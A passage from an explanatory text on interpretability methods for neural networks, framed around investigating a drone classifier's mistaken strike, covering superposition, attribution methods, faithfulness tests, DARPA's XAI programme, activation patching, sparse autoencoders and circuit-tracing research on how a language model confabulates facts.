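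The lorry's classifier needs that ability to recognise a launcher from an angle missing from its training pictures. The same mechanism could also cause the error, because training on launchers with long tubes could raise the launcher score of anything with a long bright cylinder on top, including a rolled tarpaulin. In that case, every training picture may have been labelled correctly, and no individual weight would be wrong.

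Hinton and colleagues also describe a kind of confabulation, in which a network can settle into a pattern it never stored, produced by the combined traces of several stored patterns. There is no sharp line between this and a genuine memory. They were writing about simple memory networks, so the comparison with today's language models is loose, but it suggests why an investigator should not expect anything inside the network to distinguish an invented sentence in an intelligence summary from a true one.

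Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to several different things. Neuroscientists once reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain, but the same neuron also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends* (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). Other neurons respond to many unrelated features, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls these neurons "polysemantic". A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a mention of a ship. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in vision networks match a single feature, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

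An engineer might still try to label a neuron by looking for a common theme in the inputs that activate it most. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which researchers tried this with random combinations of neurons and found coherent themes about as often as they did for single neurons. A convincing theme is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron does.

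### Superposition

One explanation for these mixtures is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two neurons, for example, has two dimensions, so it can represent only two features if their directions must be at right angles to each other, but it can represent three without that restriction.

Shi and colleagues work through this case. Suppose the three features are a tube, a camouflage net and a row of eight wheels, and their directions are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the sum points along that feature's arrow. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each feature that is present reduces the readings of the other two by half its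 strength. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

| Strength of tube, net, wheels | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. Two features of equal strength are each recovered at half strength, and a strong feature can hide a weak one completely. When all three are present at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present. No analysis of those activations can tell the two cases apart, so the engineer would have to go back to the picture.

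Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training alone can produce such arrangements. They generated artificial data in which each feature was usually absent and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, penalizing errors on the more important features more heavily. With 20 features, five dimensions and every feature always present, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them in shared dimensions, starting with the less important ones, and often placed two features in exactly opposite directions. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly, while a network without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

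A network can store two features in a single dimension with little average error if both are rare. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the network keeps one and ignores the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, it misses both when they occur together and makes no error otherwise, so its expected squared error is 2p². With p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.005, but the network fails on the rare inputs that contain both features.

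*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. These criteria conflict in a targeting system, where a red cross on a vehicle's roof is both rare and safety-critical. Training responds to how often a feature appears and how much an error on it worsens the training score. Unless the developers add pictures of the emblem or increase the penalty for errors on it, training does little to keep it separate from other features.

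Superposition may also help explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Each change can push slightly on many overlapping directions, and the pushes add up. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment with small synthetic models in which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the network had as many dimensions as classes. The evidence from full-sized image networks is less direct, and researchers have not established how much of their vulnerability comes from superposition.

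Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Theory has since become more precise without settling that question. According to Shi and colleagues, work from 2026 shows that a layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features present at once if one fixed linear formula is to recover every possible combination of features. A method that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from logarithmic factors. An engineer who fails to find a feature with a linear test therefore cannot conclude that the network lacks it.

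The survey also warns against treating polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition. If two features have directions at right angles and someone rotates both by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and rotating them back separates the features perfectly. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance from the random initial weights, even in a layer with more neurons than features. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network of realistic size. The weights are similarly hard to interpret in all these cases, because individual neurons don't correspond to individual features. Methods that decompose activations try to find units that do.

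### A complete record without a short description

Even so, the cause of an output is not hidden. The weights and the input together determine the output, or, for a language model, the probabilities of the next fragment. Someone who has kept both can rerun the network on the same frame and write down every intermediate number. For the short vehicle in the small network, the full causal record is brief. The first sum was −0.1, so the first neuron gave 0. The second neuron gave 0.7, and the last step multiplied that by −1. A classifier with 20 million weights has the same kind of record, but it contains at least 20 million multiplications, which would take more than seven months to read at one per second.

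The Patriot's software was also too long to take in at a glance, but its fault could be described briefly because programmers had built the software from quantities that people already used, such as elapsed time and velocity, and one of those was wrong. Training a neural network produces whatever intermediate numbers reduce the error, and there may be no words for them.

A network's error may still have a short explanation. If the tarpaulin alone raised the lorry's launcher score, "the network reacted to the tarpaulin" is a good summary of millions of multiplications. In another frame, the score might have risen because of thousands of small influences from the road, the shadows and the paintwork, and any explanation that named only one of them would be false. Only tests on the particular frame can show which kind of error occurred.

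### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the problem by building models whose workings people can follow. In her view, a separate explanation of an opaque model "must be wrong" somewhere, since an explanation that fully matched the model would be the model itself. If the explanation agrees with the model's output 90 per cent of the time, the user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10 per cent. An explanation may even agree with the output every time and still rely on different features.

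This argument is strong against summaries of a whole network but weaker against explanations of a single output. In the small network, the explanation "only the first neuron was active, so the score was 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2" is exactly right for the long vehicle and shorter than the whole model. For images, an exact explanation is still far too long, and shortening it brings back the risk of error that worries Rudin.

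Cynthia Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of facts about people and equipment. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. A computer search found three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, that had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. COMPAS is not a neural network, so this comparison shows only that a complicated score is sometimes no better than a simple one. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on the same data. Using the models' results to find and correct faults in the data produced larger gains.

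Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable alternatives performed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which the organisation would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that this would nearly rule out opaque models for such decisions.

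A drone camera delivers pixels rather than a table of facts, and no short list of rules about individual pixels can recognise a launcher, because the same pixel may show a tube in one frame and a road in the next. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes a network with an extra layer that compares parts of the new image with parts of training images. For a photograph of a sparrow, it finds that the head resembles the head of one training bird and the throat that of another, and it adds up the weighted similarities to choose the species. These comparisons are the last step of the computation, so they show a user how the network chose its answer rather than an explanation guessed afterwards. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder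 to train.

The engineer might see at once that such a classifier had matched the lorry's tarpaulin to a missile tube in a particular training picture. That would be enough to choose new training pictures. It would not explain why the network rated the two as similar, because the similarity is still computed by ordinary layers, which have all the difficulties described above. Accuracy on clear photographs of birds is also weak evidence of accuracy on small, blurred vehicles seen from several kilometres away.

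The case for readable models is stronger in the parts of a military system that work on records instead of images, such as the resident's risk score in the Airwars story. Rudin shows a scoring system for rearrest with only five items, four that add a point and one that subtracts one. A risk score built like that could still be wrong, and its records could be out of date, but a reviewer with three minutes could see which entries had produced the score of 7.

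## Methods that trace an output to parts of the input

Feature-attribution methods try to score how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to one output. A reviewer could then look up what produced the output, as they can with the entries behind a readable risk score. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. An investigator of the lorry strike would hope for a map that is bright on the rolled tarpaulin, or on a patch of glare, and dark elsewhere.

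### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the set of coefficients in the formula that a network follows close to one input. Each coefficient is the rate at which the launcher score would change if one colour value of one pixel rose slightly. A gradient saliency map shows the size of each coefficient as brightness.

In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the gradient at (0.8, 1) is 2 for both the brightness of the load and the length of the vehicle. This correctly predicts the effect of a small change in either input, but it does not explain how the score came to be 1.6. The gradient can also be zero for an input that raised the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the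 gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average for each feature by the total change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

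Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps.

For the long vehicle at (0.8, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the path is (0.8α, α), and the second neuron never becomes active. The first becomes active when 1.8α exceeds 1, five ninths of the way along. After that the gradient is 2 for both inputs, so its average over the whole path is 2 × 4/9 ≈ 0.89. Brightness gets 0.8 × 0.89 ≈ 0.71 and length gets 0.89. The two add up to 1.6, the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, as the property called completeness requires.

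With (1, 1) as the baseline, the score starts at 2 and only brightness changes along the path, from 1 to 0.8. Brightness gets −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 and length gets 0. So brightness raised the score in the first calculation but lowered it in the second. Both are right, because the first explains why the score is higher than for a short vehicle with a dark load, and the second why it is lower than for the longest vehicle with the brightest load. The error does not determine which comparison an investigator should make. A good baseline for the lorry might be the same scene without glare, if such a picture is available.

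Integrated gradients have one clear advantage for an investigator, which is that they depend only on the function the network computes. The version of the small network with one neuron's weights multiplied by ten therefore gets the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues show that some rival methods lack this property. They also argued that theirs was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfy, but neither these axioms nor the earlier results help an investigator choose a baseline.

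With the usual black baseline, a pixel that is already black does not change along the path, so it gets a score of zero however much it matters. If a dark shadow under the tarpaulin made it look like a tube, the map would leave the shadow out. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, got better results by averaging over 16 baselines of random noise.

### Covering parts of the input

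Occlusion requires no access to the weights. An engineer covers one part of the input, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. In the small network, setting brightness to 0 lowers the score from 1.6 to 0, and setting length to 0 lowers it from 1.6 to −0.8. The two drops, 1.6 and 2.4, add up to 4.0, far more than the original score, because removing either feature also removes the effect that depends on both.

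If the tarpaulin and the glare would each have been enough for a "launcher" label, occlusion gives both a low score, because covering only one of them changes little. A grey patch on the lorry's roof may also lower the network's "launcher" score simply because nothing like it appeared in the training data.

Random masking accounts for combinations of parts by covering many parts at once. The best-known version, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), runs the network on many randomly masked copies of an image. The score for each part is the average output over the copies in which that part was visible. *Explainable AI*, Turek's slides on a research programme of the Pentagon agency DARPA, shows the method on a satellite image that a network labelled "solar farm" with 63 per cent confidence and "shopping mall" with 23 per cent. RISE produced a separate map for each label. An investigator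 of the lorry strike could compare the maps for "launcher" and "lorry".

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The software adds the features to the baseline one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In the small network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, there are only two orders. If brightness is added first, it changes the score by −0.8 and length then adds 2.4. If length is added first, it changes nothing and brightness then adds 1.6. The averages are 0.4 for brightness and 1.2 for length, which again add up to 1.6. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so SHAP, the most popular software of this kind, samples combinations and covers pixels in groups.

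| Method, applied to the small network at (0.8, 1) | Brightness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Random masking, replacing with 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The numbers in the table are exact, apart from rounding in the second row. In this network, which is simple enough to write out in full, length matters exactly as much as brightness by one method and three times as much by another. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can be a matter of taste. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a first input of 1, a second of 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally.

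### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the input closest to the actual one that would have produced a different output. Suppose the small network reports a launcher whenever its score is above zero. The nearest point to (0.8, 1) with a score of zero is (0.4, 0.6), at a distance of 0.566. This suggests that brightness and length mattered equally, since both fall by 0.4. But the score is also zero at (0.62, 0.46), which is nearly as close, at a distance of 0.569, and there length falls three times as much as brightness. If only brightness may change, because the vehicle's length is fixed, brightness has to fall to 0.

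Anyone with access to the network can check a counterfactual by running the network on the altered input, but a heat map can't be checked this way. For images, however, the smallest change that alters the label is often a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, like those attackers use to fool classifiers. Such a pattern accurately reflects how the network behaves but doesn't help an investigator, so developers limit the search to changes that people can recognise. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents* (Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues) describes StylEx, which uses an image generator to alter one visible attribute at a time. The result then also depends on what the generator adds. If it replaces the tarpaulin with wooden crates, the launcher score may fall because of the crates rather than the missing tarpaulin.

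### Tests of faithfulness

A heat map can look convincing even when it depends little on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain anything the network learned.

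Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while working back through the layers, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once. However, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so an analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted the map.

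*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. This weakens the case for rejecting a method outright, but a developer would still have to repeat the test on the classifier and kind of scene in question before trusting the method on drone video.

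In broader experiments from November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on three image collections, using two classifiers and nine measures of quality. One measure was the similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random other class, where 1 means identical. Guided Backprop scored 0.98 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.86, which supports the suspicion that they mainly trace objects. Guided Grad-CAM also put its brightest pixel on the object more often than any other method, 91 per cent of the time. The fact that a map highlights the lorry is therefore weak evidence that it explains the label.

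For another measure, which is more relevant to an investigation, the researchers removed random sets of pixels and calculated how well the pixels' combined scores predicted the fall in the output. The correlation was 0.02 for integrated gradients with a black baseline and 0.21 for the version that averages over noise baselines. That version came first on seven of the nine measures, but a correlation of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

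The classifiers had labelled all of these pictures correctly, but an investigator needs maps that work on errors. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight methods on models that answer questions about images, and treated right and wrong answers separately. Its own method, VTRACE, did best on both. This suggests that a developer can choose a method by testing it on correct outputs, although even the best of the eight may still give an inaccurate map of an error.

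Faithfulness also has several definitions that can conflict. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one common measure is how far the output falls when the top-scoring features are removed, and another is how far it falls when only those features remain. If the tarpaulin or the glare alone were enough to produce the output, a map that highlighted only the tarpaulin would fail the first test and pass the second.

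### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a past bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. In a dispute over a military strike, a contractor and a lawyer for the victims could each find a reputable method that supported their case.

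Some problems with these methods are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a network adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. The theorem is about inferring from these scores how the network behaves near the input, for example whether more glare would raise the launcher score.

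Two networks can receive the same attribution even though they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each network takes brightness as its only input and has a score of 0 at a brightness of 0. Network A's score rises steadily to 1.6 at a brightness of 0.8 and continues to rise. Network B's score climbs to 2 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls to 1.6 at 0.8 and continues to fall. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires an attribution of 1.6 for both networks at 0.8, but a slight increase in brightness would raise A's score and lower B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two such behaviours near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of networks contains one network of each kind with identical attributions. A rule for telling them apart from the attributions alone therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

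Guarantees cover the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and examined 20 examples per dataset. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, then checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel, and an investigator would want to know about a whole object, such as a tarpaulin.

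They recommend testing the network directly by running it on many altered inputs. For ten pixels and a network whose output changes no faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For an image classifier, this takes minutes. To test whether the label depends on the tarpaulin, an engineer could replace it with many plausible loads and see how often the label changes. The engineer would use the heat map as a guide to which parts of the image to replace.

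Correlated features can also make rankings of feature importance unstable. Long vehicles tend to have more wheels, so one classifier could rely on length and another, equally accurate, on the number of wheels. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each network, remain stable when developers retrain it, and rank every feature. Rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over many retrained networks makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

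Stability matters less than Caraker and colleagues suggest when an investigator is examining a single strike, because the investigator wants to know which cue the network in service used, even if a retrained copy would have used another. Their result is still a good reason to keep that exact version of the network, since analyzing its successor could point to the wrong cue.

Language models do not seem to be easier to explain this way. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.26 to 0.28. They had no detectable relation to its direction, so they could not show whether a feature had made an output more or less likely.

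### What attribution has exposed

Even imprecise attribution methods can find gross faults. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021) describes a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. An attribution method developed by Fuxin Li, a computer scientist at the university, revealed that the network was relying partly on a large letter "R", which marks the right side of the image. Testing its accuracy on more X-rays from the same hospitals could easily have missed this, because the letter would have been just as useful in those images.

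The letter was easy to find because it occupied a small, distinct area, appeared in many images, and was obviously unrelated to the disease. An engineer could also confirm the finding by erasing the letter and running the network again. The same approach might reveal that a classifier had learned to associate launchers with a certain type of road. Glare that affected a single frame would be harder to identify, and thousands of small influences would be harder still.

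Published work on military target recognition is less encouraging. Stramandinoli and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon used a public collection of satellite images with 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft. Because a recognition system might come from a vendor who keeps its workings secret, they trained a second network as a stand-in and applied Grad-CAM to that. In the better examples, where the task was to count engines, the maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines. In others, they highlighted irrelevant features or an area at the edge of the picture, almost entirely off the aircraft. A stand-in for counting tail fins did not seem to work at all, and the collection had too few military aircraft for useful results on those.

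Even perfect maps would have explained only the stand-in network. The Raytheon team trained its prototype on the correct engine counts, so nothing in its training made it likely to repeat another network's mistakes. If a stand-in labels the lorry correctly, a map of its output cannot explain the original network's error. An investigator needs the original network, or at least the right to run it on altered pictures, which a purchasing contract would have to secure in advance.

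### DARPA's programme

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA tried to solve the problem on a larger scale with its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), the programme aimed to let future "warfighters" understand, appropriately trust and manage AI partners without giving up much accuracy. Turek, who led the programme, lists what a user should then be able to say, including "I know why you erred". As an example of the problem, he describes a system that classifies an incident as a ceasefire violation with 93 per cent confidence and gives no reason.

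Eleven research teams in DARPA's explainable AI programme worked on how to explain recommendations to an analyst and an autonomous system's actions to its operator. Some tried to make the inner workings of deep networks clearer, some built models that people could understand from the start, and others treated the network as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme also needed to find out what people require psychologically from an explanation.

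Turek reports that in the first user trials, people preferred systems with explanations and their trust became more appropriate. However, explanations only sometimes helped them predict what the system would do, and incorrect explanations made matters worse. By the end, about 12,700 people had taken part in studies. DARPA concluded that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but only if the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also hurt performance.

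*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one of the final trials, which used a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants played alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after receiving explanations of its behaviour. They could choose when to use the helper, so it helped to know its weaknesses. The explanations improved their understanding and their results. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone was responsible.

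In another trial, at Oregon State University, people watched replays of a simplified StarCraft game and looked for faults in the AI that played it. They could pause the replay and compare the outcome the AI had predicted for each option with what actually happened. A large gap suggested a fault, such as predicting that damaged bases would be repaired, which the rules do not allow. When participants explored freely, their success varied widely. The researchers then had them follow an after-action review, the routine armed forces use to go over a mission step by step, and the participants found far more faults, more consistently.

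This is probably the programme's most useful result for investigators, who also have time and recordings, but it is less relevant to an operator with seconds to decide. In a game, anyone can check the AI's predictions against fixed rules, whereas after a strike people may still dispute what was on the road.

### Explanations and the detection of errors

Much of the other evidence concerns whether people like explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review that found a large share of studies relied on questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that nearly any explanation will do well when compared with no explanation, and that most raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. A contractor's survey showing that operators are satisfied is therefore poor evidence that an explanation screen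 works.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 85 of 100 labels are right and 15 are wrong. Without explanations, an operator accepts 70 of the right labels and rejects 9 of the wrong ones, making 79 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 80 of the right labels and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions. The operator has become more accurate but catches fewer errors. Similarly, in the drone-intrusion experiment of 2026, accuracy rose with explanations while people became much worse at keeping to their own judgement when they should have. Krishna and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes.

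These results seem to contradict DARPA's conclusion that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difference may be whether the explanation contains something a person can recognise as a mistake. The letter "R" and the belief about damaged bases were obviously wrong to anyone who knew about X-rays or the rules of the game. A heat map centred on the lorry's roof looks equally reasonable whether the object there is a missile tube or a rolled tarpaulin.

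## Reading the network's internal activity and asking the model itself

A heat map may show that the lorry's tarpaulin raised the launcher score without showing whether the network treated it as a missile tube or reacted to its brightness. The activations of the middle layers may show which it did. Researchers call the study of these activations mechanistic interpretability. Language models also allow an easier method, in which an investigator reads the reasoning the model wrote before its answer or asks it for its reasons afterwards.

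### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small formula that predicts a property of the input from the activations of one layer. To find out whether the lorry's classifier registers glare, an engineer could run it on frames with and without glare, store one layer's activations a for each frame, and fit the weights v and the constant c in

p(glare) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·a + c))

If the formula also works on frames that the engineer held back, the layer contains information about glare. The held-back frames are essential because, with 400 frames and 500 activations per frame, some formula will almost always separate the frames perfectly, even if the engineer assigns the labels "glare" and "no glare" at random.

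A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose the two-neuron network from the earlier sections had a third neuron that measured glare exactly but had an outgoing weight of zero. A probe would read the glare perfectly from this neuron, although glare would have no effect on the launcher score.

Activation patching tests for such an effect. The engineer runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from the second run into the first, and lets the network finish its computation. For example, the two inputs could be a vehicle of medium length with a bright load, at (0.8, 0.5), and the same vehicle with a darker load, at (0.4, 0.5). With the bright load, both neurons have activation 0.3, so the score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the network reports a launcher because the score is above zero. With the darker load, both activations and the score are 0.

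| Values copied from the dark run into the bright run | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Launcher |
| First neuron | −0.3 | Not a launcher |
| Second neuron | 0.6 | Launcher |
| Both neurons | 0 | Not a launcher |

The first neuron caused the label, and the second made it less likely. A heat map of the input could not have shown this. The last row is uninformative because replacing every value in a layer always reproduces the output of the other run.

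Like occlusion, patching can miss a cause when another cause would have been enough on its own. The result depends on the second input, and a patched network may contain a combination of activations that no real picture would produce. The number of runs can also grow quickly. A language model with 80 layers that reads 2,000 fragments of text has 160,000 combinations of layer and position to test, and testing individual neurons would require even more runs.

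### Separating overlapping features

Patching single neurons is of limited use when each neuron responds to several unrelated things, as happens under superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second, smaller network that an engineer trains on the activations of the first. It turns the activations a into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list:

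f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + d

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants b and d to make the following quantity small:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each set of activations with few features. The engineer sets the balance between the two terms by choosing λ. Afterwards, people or software label each feature from the inputs that activate it most.

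The penalty can also produce misleading features. In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons stores a tube, a camouflage net and a row of wheels as three arrows 120 degrees apart. When the tube and the net are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 1 that points directly away from the wheels arrow. An autoencoder can rebuild this sum exactly from the tube and net features, at a penalty of 2λ. But if it has room for a fourth feature, it can use one that represents "tube under a net", at a penalty of only λ. Training then favours the combined feature, and an engineer who checks the tube feature finds it inactive even though the picture contains a tube.

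### From features to a path

A list of active features does not show how they produced the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a method from Anthropic for connecting them. The first step is to train a "replacement model", which swaps the neurons in part of a language model for features that people can interpret more easily. These features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, which can replace the neurons because it imitates their computation, whereas an autoencoder only rebuilds activations at one point in the network.

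In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. It did not imitate the neurons perfectly, so for each prompt they made up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between fragments of text, without trying to explain them.

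The software then calculates how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. In the two-neuron network at (0.8, 0.5), the equivalent contributions would be +0.6 from the first neuron and −0.3 from the second. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and contributions as lines. The software removes the weak lines, and researchers manually group features with related meanings.

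One of the simplest graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating features for California instead, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

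### How a language model invents a fact

Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach to explain why a model gives a false answer instead of reporting that it has none, an error that matters for intelligence work. The tendency begins in the first stage of training, when the model learns to continue text. When the researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without its usual chat format and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about anyone of that name, but such a sentence normally ends with a sport.

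Later training teaches the model to act as an assistant and admit ignorance. When asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model output an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph for this answer, one path ran through features related to sport, which promoted naming a sport. A competing path ran through a group of "can't answer" features, which promoted an apology and outweighed the first path. Features that respond to almost any question put to the assistant activated the "can't answer" group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further.

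The model answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. Features associated with Jordan activated a group of features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

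The model made an error when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known and co-wrote the study, the model declined to name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in Karpathy's case, the model declined to name a paper for him too.

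The model apparently invented an answer because the person's name was familiar. This familiarity switched off the default refusal, even though the model lacked the particular fact, and the model then produced the most plausible title available. A ship whose name appears often in the training data, but whose cargo does not, could trigger the same error. Only an analysis of the model involved could show whether the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo arose in this way.

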